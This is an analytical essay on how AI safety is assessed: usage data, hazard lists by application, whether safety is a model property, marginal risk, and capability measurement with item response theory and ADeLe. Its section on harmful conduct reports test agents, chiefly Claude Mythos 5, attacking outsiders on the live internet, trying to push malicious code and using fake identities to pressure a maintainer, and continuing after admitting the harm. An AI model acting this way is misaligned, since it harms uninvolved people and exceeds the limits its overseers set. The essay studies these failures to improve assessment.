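Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts conversations more finely, using a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, the company's chat website, in November 2025. The ten most common accounted for 24% of the sampled conversations, and the others averaged about one conversation in 4,000 each. A developer who assessed only the top ten tasks would have missed about three quarters of the conversations.

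In a later report, Anthropic (2026) examined a million Claude.ai conversations from February 2026 and found that the share of the top ten tasks had fallen to 19%. The share was 33% in another million conversations from the company's programming interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Almost all the tasks in the Claude.ai sample had already appeared in earlier ones. This overlap is the best evidence here for listing, because it suggests that a long catalogue of work tasks could be nearly complete.

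The mix of uses changes quickly. On the programming interface, the shares of automated sales outreach (including writing emails to strangers) and of automated market monitoring and investment proposals each at least doubled in three months. On ChatGPT, writing fell from 36% of use to 24% in a year, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%.

People can also do the same task in ways that carry different risks. A June report by Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into more than 30 types by what Claude produced. The most common type, explanations, made up only 17%. For blog posts and articles written in an ordinary chat, the median conversation had 13 rounds of exchange. In Claude Code, a tool in which the model works more independently, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. An assessor could therefore rely on the user to catch errors in each draft in the chat,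 but not in Claude Code.

None of these studies measures rare or malicious uses well. Chatterji and colleagues left out deleted conversations and banned accounts, so they probably undercounted misuse. They report that people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. A use that made up one message in a million would not show up in any of these breakdowns but would still occur 18,000 times a week.

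### A hazard in one application

Suppose a pharmacy builds a chatbot that reminds patients how to take their medicines. The pharmacy's records give doses in millilitres of syrup, but the chatbot is instructed to answer in milligrams. Even with an excellent model, patients could take the wrong dose, because the hazard comes from combining the model with those records. Someone testing the model alone would never see the records. An assessor using Khlaaf's method would have a good chance of noticing the mismatch, because they would have to consider the input data, the interface and the patients reading the answers.

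A list of applications works well here. It would also work for the hiring study in which researchers found racial and gender gaps once they added an employer's details to the prompt, because anyone assessing that application would test the employer's actual prompt.

### A fault that many applications inherit

Now suppose the model itself has a fault that reverses the day and month in a date once in 10,000 answers. Companies have built 200 applications on the model, and each tests its own application on 1,000 cases. About 19 of the companies would see the fault, nearly all of them just once, and they could easily dismiss it as a fluke. If the developer ran the same 200,000 tests, it would see about 20 reversed dates and could look for a common cause.

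The arithmetic assumes that the fault is equally common everywhere, which is seldom true of real faults. But it shows how separate assessments can waste evidence. They can also limit the benefit of repairs, because a company that fixes the problem by adding a line to its own prompt doesn't fix it for the other 199.

Khlaaf argues that even when several applications share a risk, its source and consequences can differ, so each application still needs its own assessment. She is right about the consequences, since a reversed date does less harm on a party invitation than on a prescription. Her point about the source is less convincing, because in this example the error comes from the same model weights every time. Assessing applications one by one would catch some faults inherited from the model, but only piecemeal unless someone collected and compared the results.

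### Deliberate misuse

Khlaaf's rule calls for an assessment of each intended use, which leaves out fraud, because no company intends it. The aviation comparison also fails, because nobody can turn an airliner into a submarine, but the right prompt may get a homework-tutoring app to write phishing emails, since the general-purpose model it runs on can still write them.

Her method can partly account for misuse. She distinguishes security, which protects a system from hostile outsiders, from safety, which protects the outside world from the system, and she wants assessors to treat security threats as one type of hazard. Misuse has elements of both, since a hostile outsider uses the system to harm somebody else. The tutor's assessors could still list phishing as a hazard and respond by adding a filter or by limiting the tutor to questions about the set homework.

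Fraud would belong on the list for nearly every application that accepts free text. No list would cover a fraudster who bypassed the applications by using the developer's programming interface or downloading a model whose weights are public. Usage data would not help much either, because fraud can rely on the same abilities as legitimate work, such as writing emails to strangers, which Anthropic reports as one of the growing legitimate uses. An application list will therefore miss much deliberate misuse, which is one reason developers test models directly for abilities that would enable severe harm.

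### Harmful conduct that nobody asked for

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise. Agents had to solve a challenge inside a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, an agent acted on the real internet against people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

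In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a set-up error also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, although similar conduct occurred in runs with correct instructions.

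This was a single application with a clear purpose, run by specialists in AI risk. They had considered the danger of open internet access and accepted it for earlier models, but AISI says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In hindsight, it is easy to identify the missing hazard, which is that an agent with a hard task and open internet access may attack outsiders. That hazard would still have fitted awkwardly into Khlaaf's categories, because all eight of her user roles belong to people somewhere in the system's life cycle, and the maintainer had no part in it.

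AISI's later investigation indicates that much of the hazard came from the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each attempted to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or less, and two of them never did. The application was identical each time, so an assessment based on one of the safer models would have badly underestimated the hazard after a switch to Mythos 5.

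The exact rates need some caution. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its written reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in a test of their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement was due to this suspicion.

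They also replayed the July incident in simulation to see what would stop the attack. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of their earlier progress, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section to the summary that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Instructions are one of the main controls a company has when it builds an application, and here they helped a great deal but were not fully reliable. A company would normally put such a rule in its own instructions to the model, where it might work better than in a summary.

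Separate incidents support the same conclusion. Anthropic investigated cases of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 showed similarly biased reasoning, and could not find a single root cause in the model's training. That case was also a cybersecurity exercise, so we can't infer from it how the model would behave in customer service.

Assessors could have caught the July hazard with a list of applications, but only if they had already known something about the model. Once they knew it, much of the remedy was to change the application. AISI is restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time, and checking that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. It now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit. That advice applies across applications, whether an agent books travel or attacks test networks.

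### Listing hazards by source

Some catalogues sort hazards by their source. The *International AI Safety Report* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. At the end of its report, AISI similarly distinguishes between harm from people who deliberately misuse models and harm from agents that exceed their authority. Such a catalogue can include misuse and unrequested conduct without naming an application, even before any application has produced an example. AISI notes that deception by an agent in pursuit of a goal was largely theoretical until recently, but people who listed hazards by source already had a category for it.

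Khlaaf finds these catalogues insufficient. She says that a well-known 2021 survey of the harms of language models, by Weidinger and colleagues, does not capture how a harm would arise in a specific system, how probable it would be or how an assessor should look for it. She also says that a list of hazard sources she and colleagues drew up in 2022 for models that write code is too general to support a systematic search. Her criticism is fair, because the word "malfunction" would not lead an assessor to the millilitres in the pharmacy example.

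The two approaches are more compatible than her criticism suggests, and her own assessment table has a column for the source of each hazard. A developer could keep one catalogue of the model's hazards, with evidence for each, and give it to the companies that build on the model. The pharmacy's assessors would then learn that the model sometimes reverses dates, and would only have to work out what that could do to a patient. They would still need to look for hazards that come from the pharmacy itself, which the developer's catalogue could not contain.

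### What counts as a failure?

Any list of hazards must define each one precisely enough that a model could fail a test for it. Manheim argues that calling a system safe means nothing unless someone has said what would make it unsafe. He compares a model with a metal rod, which engineers rate for a certain load, duration and temperature range. A rod fails if it bends too far under those conditions, and the same rod can pass for one use and fail for another. Developers publish no such rating for a language model. Their testers look for known kinds of failure, but there is no agreed standard for which failures matter or where the model should not be used. Manheim therefore considers a released model unsafe unless it comes with a stated use, evidence that it meets a standard for that use, and a warning against other uses.

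Several readers objected to that last step. They argued that a rod that meets a standard would be just as strong if nobody had written the standard, although it would then be foolish to build a car with it. People can also talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though no standard defines a safe one. The readers were distinguishing whether a thing is safe from whether anyone is entitled to call it safe. Manheim largely accepted the distinction and said he was objecting to companies calling their models safe without any account of what could go wrong.

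A more practical objection is that people recognise some dangers without a written standard. Nobody would need a specification to call a system unsafe if it killed most life on Earth. Testers can also search for dangers, as an outside group did before OpenAI released GPT-4. The group tried to get the model to do dangerous things and largely failed. One reader argued that this was evidence about the model's safety, because the testers were more likely to succeed if the model was easy to make dangerous. Manheim replied that people who can recognise a danger already have an idea of what unsafe means, even if they have never written it down. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens his position considerably. If an informal idea is enough, a test can be meaningful without a standard or a list of applications, provided that the testers say what they were looking for.

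Another reader pointed out that "safe" for a building roughly means it doesn't collapse, whereas a system that can talk about anything could cause almost any kind of harm. Manheim answered that building safety also covers radon, air quality and the size of fire exits. Builders did not start with that list, and he is right that having many possible failures to list is no excuse for not listing any. But a building's hazards are much easier to list completely because it stays on its site and has a known purpose.

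The July test supports both sides of this argument. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not yet clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. Once staff saw what Mythos 5 had done, they recognised it as a failure and shut down every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring, which had picked up unusual data transfers. Nobody had set up monitoring for an agent attacking strangers, because nobody had listed it as a hazard.

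## Can a model be called safe or unsafe apart from its use?

Manheim's readers argued about whether a model can be called safe without a standard for its use. In March 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor addressed a similar question in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety make no sense until someone specifies the context in which people will use the model. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

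The essay is mainly about misuse, a term it uses for cheating on homework as well as crime. According to the essay, the argument also applies to bias, accidents and other failures, though less strongly.

### The model sees only part of the plan

Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into clicking a link or opening an attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person using public information. But such an email may say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should open the attached file, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page, which the model is not given. A model could avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write emails, which would also stop people from using it to write marketing emails.

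In response to worries that models would tell terrorists how to create pathogens, Narayanan and Kapoor say that this information is already on the internet. The hard parts are getting the raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A model might help with those steps, but most of the questions a terrorist asked it would be ordinary ones about synthetic biology. To be sure that a model never helped a terrorist, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering questions.

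Research on social media found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could therefore aid disinformation, because a propagandist could have it summarise news stories accurately and then add misleading context.

In each case the request looks harmless, and the model can't see the facts that make it harmful. A year later, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, made the point more generally. An attacker might use a model to scan social media, pick targets, write the emails and exploit the accounts of people who fall for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself, although exploiting the accounts arguably is. They add that the plan joining the tasks exists only in the attacker's software.

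Biology is the weakest of the three examples. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that general-purpose models can help a graduate student fix a PCR (a standard laboratory method for copying DNA) that keeps failing. Narayanan and Kapoor counted practical laboratory problems among the hard parts, so if models can help with them, it is less reassuring that the written information was already online. Their point about context still holds, because the student and a terrorist may ask the same question.

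The essay allows some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The same goes for reproducing copyrighted text the model has memorised. The original version also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but still think that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

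That correction changes the argument more than they acknowledge. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context, then the missing context alone doesn't determine what the model should do. The answer also depends on how much legitimate use the refusal would block and how much harm it would prevent. Refusing to write emails would block a huge amount of legitimate use. In biology, a developer could have the model refuse a few very specific requests with little effect on most users, though a determined attacker might manage without the answers.

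### Making a model proof against misuse

Readers can easily confuse three conclusions that these examples might suggest: that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse, that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing its context, and that nobody can measure its capabilities without knowing its context.

The examples are good evidence that no developer can make a useful model that can't be misused. The misuse doesn't depend on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. For example, a phisher can ask for a polite email about a deadline.

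But a safeguard can be worth having even if it is incomplete. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that it sometimes makes sense to put safety measures in the model, and sometimes in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He says that choosing well takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either option are unhelpful.

O'Keefe uses "model property" more loosely than Narayanan and Kapoor. He asks where safeguards should go, while they mostly ask whether anyone can settle questions of safety by looking at the model alone. Their practical advice is also milder than their title. They say that training models to refuse some requests is not useless, and in their 2025 essay they credit it with reducing harmful and biased outputs and hindering casual wrongdoers. But they still start from the view that the primary defences against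 misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners, browser warnings and staff training against phishing, and checks on people who order the materials for bioweapons. O'Keefe would decide case by case.

His approach requires knowing what each kind of safeguard is good for. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts safeguards into three layers. Developers can control what goes into the training data, alter the model's weights or internal representations, or filter the finished model's inputs, outputs and actions. The paper recommends combining all three because each fails in a different way when used alone.

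Controlling the training data would be hopeless against phishing, because the developer would have to remove every ordinary email. Removing data is more promising when the target is a small body of specialised research on pathogens that few users need. Filters around the model are easy to update, but anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without them. The developer of a model with public weights therefore has to rely mostly on the training data and the weights themselves, and a downloader can change the weights by fine-tuning.

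Developers can also give a system some of the context that the model lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) observes that existing safeguards usually infer context from the conversation, where an attacker can make it up, for example by claiming to be a virologist. The paper proposes verifying facts about users instead, such as their institution, or checking their identity as banks do. The system could then let the model answer a sensitive question only for users with the right credentials.

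Verified credentials partly answer an objection in the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a model would need a great deal of personal information to judge a user's intentions, and that providing it would break the security rule that each part of a system should have no more access than it needs. With verified credentials, the system needs only a record of whether the user has passed the check. That could work for advanced virology, where legitimate users are few and most have employers who can vouch for them. It would not help with phishing, because everyone has a legitimate reason to write emails.

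Developers that run a model on their own computers can also use more information than the model has when it answers a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor expect misuse to be much easier to identify afterwards, when an analyst can compare hundreds of requests from one account with an actual attack. They acknowledged in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence on how well this worked, because developers disclosed so little.

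### Calling a model unsafe

One reader of Manheim's post went further than Narayanan and Kapoor and said that only a model's applications can be unsafe, leaving aside the possibility that the model develops goals of its own in training.

Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, defends a similar view with the example of a system that can return only two answers, "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". The system is safe because an engineer restricted its outputs, however clever the model inside is and whatever it is "thinking".

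The example is sound, but the system is safe because it uses almost nothing of what the model can do. Companies pay for general-purpose models because they want more than two answers, and the agents in AISI's July test could write and run code on the open internet. When a system gives its model more freedom, the system's safety depends more on what the model does.

A model can be dangerous apart from any particular use, in the same sense that dynamite is. Dynamite in a locked bunker harms nobody, and neither does a model stored on a disk. People still call dynamite dangerous because it can cause serious harm in many of the places where someone might put it. "Dangerous" in this sense describes what a thing would do across a range of circumstances.

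The same reader thought the outside group that tested GPT-4 before its release had shown that the model was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways in any system that wasn't already dangerous without it. This conclusion covers a very wide range of applications. The reader found it very impressive for a new AI model but not by the standards of any other field, and compared it to a carmaker proving that a car's entertainment system will never drive the car off a cliff. Manheim replied that one would expect carmakers to keep the entertainment system separate from the controls, but that they don't always do so.

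How much we need to know about how two models will be used to judge which is safer depends on the models. Suppose model A causes 2 harmful incidents per million conversations in customer service and 10 per million in coding, while model B causes 4 and 30. B is less safe for any mix of the two jobs. If B caused only 1 incident per million in customer service, the safer model would depend on the job, and a shop should choose B for customer service while a software company should choose A for coding.

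Models hardly differ in the phishing example, because any competent one will write the email. A buyer learns nothing from comparing models on it, but they may still differ in safety in other respects. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, found large differences in how often models attacked outsiders in the same simulated scenarios.

Several readers of AI as Normal Technology made related objections to the 2024 essay. One said it confuses the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they can't cause a safety problem. This is a fair criticism of the title, but less so of the text, which is mostly about misuse. Another reader, who teaches law, pointed out that people also misuse aircraft and medicines, yet governments still require both to be safe in ordinary use. Others asked about a model that does something malicious without being told to. Knowing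 more about the user would not explain that kind of harm, because the user has done nothing wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) consider catastrophic harm from a misaligned model speculative, and think the main defences against it are outside the model. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several parts of their position, including the idea that people can control AI systems well enough without making the models themselves trustworthy.

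AISI's July test gives some support to each side. Staff shut the agents down once they saw what had happened, but this was the kind of test meant to reveal bad conduct before it matters. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) had warned that an advanced system could do harm during development and testing, before deployment. An assessment that begins with the intended application would come too late to prevent that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that a test with live internet access is itself a context, but then someone has to assess the model before running the test.

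*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former AISI risk modeller about how people could lose control of AI, calls safety a property of the whole system. Someone can hold this view without thinking that loss of control is a remote risk. On this view, the model is one part of the system, and an engineer would still want to know how that part behaves.

### Measuring ability without knowing the purpose

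The three examples in the 2024 essay count against the idea that nobody can measure a model's capabilities without context. Narayanan and Kapoor knew that models could write persuasive, personalised emails because they had tested the models. A marketer and a fraudster rely on the same ability, so one test is informative about both uses.

A better argument for that idea has nothing to do with misuse. *AI as systems not just models* compares a model to a car engine and argues that even skill at mathematics belongs to the whole system. The software that picks words from the model's probabilities might also generate several answers and keep the best, or pass the arithmetic to a calculator. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of attempts, a system that makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer will succeed about 97% of the time.

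An evaluator has to report the tools and the number of attempts along with the score, but can choose those conditions without knowing who will use the model or why. For example, "solves 97% of these problems with ten attempts and a checker" is a complete statement of a result, even though it doesn't mention the user or their purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to do more of this kind of testing. Red teams, whose job is to try to make a system do harmful things, usually ask whether someone could misuse a model. Narayanan and Kapoor say the answer is always yes, and that red teams should instead find out what new abilities the latest models give attackers. For example, defenders would need early warning if a system could carry out a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim and writing the phishing email to taking over the account, copying the data and hiding the evidence. In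 politics, red teams would watch for the ability to keep up a persuasive conversation over a long period.

To find out what attackers could do with a model, red teams would have to build the best attack tools they could, which developers have little reason to do. Developers can train a model to stop giving "dangerous" answers, and so avoid bad publicity. But if they found that a model could be turned into a hacking tool, they might have no fix and would have to admit that they were releasing it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders with better incentives to lead the work. They also criticise an OpenAI study that measured whether a model helped people find information about biological threats, compared with using the internet. They think it matters more whether AI could help someone get a laboratory and the materials, which the study didn't test.

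Narayanan and Kapoor have stayed interested in measuring capabilities. *At a glance*, their list of their newsletter's main essays, includes the April 2026 launch of CRUX, a project for testing AI on long, messy tasks. A month later, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they wrote that evaluating models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare.

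### What a new model adds to the risk

Some of the harm that people do with a new model would have happened without it, so Narayanan and Kapoor want assessors to measure marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to that from existing models and other technology. The calculation should account for existing defences, such as spam filters. In February 2024, they and their colleagues published a framework for this and applied it to open models, whose weights anyone can download. They judged the marginal risk to be substantial for intimate images made without consent, but low for automatically finding security holes in software.

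Their 2026 essay gives the historical case for being relaxed about such tools. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers are free, so attackers have them too, but defenders gained more, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems.

The evidence from 2026 is harder to dismiss. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks. The company gave access to only about 50 organisations. Mythos was not an open model, so this alone didn't contradict the 2024 judgement. But *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports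 that by June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believed it was no longer possible to keep powerful offensive abilities out of malicious hands.

The 2024 judgement may well have been right about that year's models, but it is no longer a reliable guide to open models in general. It also concerned only finding flaws. After a fuzzer finds a flaw, a person still has to do most of the remaining work of an attack. Mythos Preview could do more of that work, so the comparison with fuzzers covers only part of what changed.

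Narayanan and Kapoor have partly changed their position. They now say AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. But they estimate open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and would rather strengthen defences than try to prevent release.

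Marginal risk can also differ from one defender to another, so the same model could make a browser safer while leaving a hospital more exposed. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier notes that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them. But in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan expect that some systems won't be repaired fast enough, and that there may be a few years of constant hacks.

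How much a model helps also differs between attackers, which an average over all of them would hide. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that the most sophisticated attackers already succeed so often that Mythos mainly makes their work cheaper. The main beneficiaries would be criminal groups and countries that lack the resources to exploit vulnerabilities on their own.

Any figure for marginal risk also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing open models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of that comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The author puts COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million, so the estimate is equivalent to one such pandemic every 300 years. The baseline is a world where nobody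 releases such models openly and closed models have strong safeguards. If the closed models were easy to misuse anyway, opening the weights would add less risk. The estimate is one person's judgement, but its baseline is unusually clear.

A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that a low marginal risk is no reason to do nothing, because a company shouldn't be content for its product to be as unsafe as whatever is already on the internet. Comparing each model only with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten successive models cuts the cost of an attack by 10%, no single release adds much risk, but by the tenth the attack costs about a third of what it did at the start. An assessor would notice this only by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point.

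## What is a capability, and how is it measured?

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI system to a high jumper to explain why capability is more useful than performance for predicting what the system will do. A jumper who has cleared 85% of her attempts may have no chance at the next bar, because the 85% depends on how high the earlier bars were. If her coach knows that she can clear two metres and no more, he can predict the result for any bar. Like the 85%, a benchmark score depends on both the model and the questions, whereas a capability, like the two metres, describes only the model.

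José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, set out this distinction for AI in a 2017 article on moving from task-oriented to ability-oriented evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a defined job, such as screening CVs. Ability-oriented evaluation estimates what a system can do and uses that estimate to predict how it will do on untested tasks. He also co-wrote the three main studies below, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

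### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Designers of school and university exams have long had the same problem, because a mark of 70% means little until someone knows how hard the paper was. Their solution is item response theory, which puts the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty on the same scale. A common version of the formula is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

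where $\theta$ (theta) is the test taker's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, or item, and $a$ is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises past ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is exactly 50%.

Take a model with an ability of 3 and items with a discrimination of 2:

| Difficulty of the item | Chance of success |
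|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 12% |

The model would score 93% on average on a benchmark with equal numbers of items at difficulties 1 and 2, but 31% on one with items at difficulties 3 and 4, even though its capability is the same.

A model with an ability of 3 fails half the items at difficulty 3, so it can't be trusted with everything up to that level. It has at least a 99% chance of success only on items with a difficulty of about 0.7 or less. Prunty and colleagues' jumper clears every bar up to two metres, but in item response theory her ability would be the height she clears half the time.

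Psychologists usually estimate abilities, difficulties and discriminations together. They give many people the same items, record who got which ones right, and find the values that make those results most probable. The difficulties are then relative to the people who took the test. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. This matters little for human adults, whose abilities as a group are fairly stable, but developers replace AI models every few months, so the group being tested keeps changing. The standard method also can't estimate an item's difficulty until somebody has attempted it, which is a problem if the aim is to predict success on new items.

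### Measuring the bar before anyone jumps

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", avoids this problem by rating each question's difficulty from its content. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues first released the method as a preprint in 2025, then published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

The method starts with 18 rubrics, which are written guides for rating how much of something a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums take longer than one and give more chances to make a mistake, but they need no more mathematics.

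In one classic puzzle, a girl leaves her marble in a basket, someone moves it while she is away, and the test taker has to say where she will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. The scales are roughly logarithmic. Level 3, for instance, is meant for questions so hard that a group would need about 1,000 people for there to be at least a 95% chance that one of them could answer. A separate rating, from 0 to 100, records how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75.

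GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. As a check, five people rated a sample of the items and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Some disagreements were large. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the people rated the demand for applied science at 0, while GPT-4o rated it at 4. The people may have counted the question as natural science, which has a separate rubric.

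Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate questions on which they also tested it. If the same blind spots affected both jobs, the model would tend to misjudge the questions it gets wrong. They found almost no such correlation on average (−0.06), though it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 on individual scales. They got similar results with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater.

The evaluator then runs a model on all the items and draws a characteristic curve for each scale, showing the share of items the model gets right at each demand level. Few items demand only one thing, so a model may fail a science question because of an error in logic. To limit this, the researchers restrict which items count toward each point. For example, the level 4 point for natural science uses only items that rate 4 on that scale and no higher than 4 on any other. They fit an S-shaped curve through the points, and the model's ability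 is the level at which its chance of success is 50%.

This gave the open model Llama-3.1-405B an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 items, of which it answered 62% correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of the 699 hardest items would lower the score to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the share of correct answers at each level would not change.

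The 18 abilities together make up the model's ability profile, and a task has a profile of demands on the same abilities. Suppose a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but only 2 of the 4 demanded on the second. An evaluator can therefore predict that the model will fail, explain why, and see that improving the third ability would not help.

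### What a "reasoning" benchmark measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers intend it to measure. Evaluators can use demand profiles to check this before any model takes the test. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model could fail it for many reasons besides weak logical reasoning. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

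These faults help explain why researchers have disagreed about whether language models can reason. A small model with 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, scored close to 100% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could use the first result to argue that the model reasons and the last to argue that it doesn't. According to Zhou and colleagues, the easy olympiad problems mostly demand about level 3 reasoning and the hard ones level 4. The model's ability is near those levels, where its curve is steepest, so a small increase in demand causes a large drop in the score. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, concludes that AI systems can reason up to a point, and that the method finds that point for each model.

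The same arithmetic can produce sudden jumps like those in the debate over emergent abilities. Suppose every item on a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 2. As successive models improve from an ability of 2 to 3 to 4, their scores go from 12% to 50% to 88%, so steady improvement looks like a breakthrough. This effect can't explain the jumps that remain when researchers score models by loss.

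Another benchmark, RIMO, presents olympiad problems in two forms, one asking for a number and the other for a proof. Models did worse on the proofs, which the RIMO paper attributes to weak mathematical reasoning. But the demand profiles of the two versions differ only slightly on reasoning. The proofs demand noticeably more skill in expressing an argument, and they are graded differently. Any of these differences could explain the lower scores.

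### How good are the predictions?

To predict results on new items, Zhou and colleagues mostly use random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees, rather than comparing the two profiles directly. They train a separate forest for each of the 15 models they studied. It takes an item's 18 demand levels and its guessing rating and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. Once the ratings exist, training each forest takes about four seconds on a laptop.

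The researchers tested the forests on three kinds of new item. The easiest were unseen questions from tasks in the training data, harder ones came from whole tasks left out of it, and the hardest came from whole benchmarks left out of it. They scored the predictions by the same measure as in the hiring test, on which guessing scores 0.5. Here it shows how well a predictor ranks questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong.

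| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ADeLe ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful ADeLe ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only how unusual, long and guessable the item is | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Bloom's taxonomy plus one difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
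| A fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

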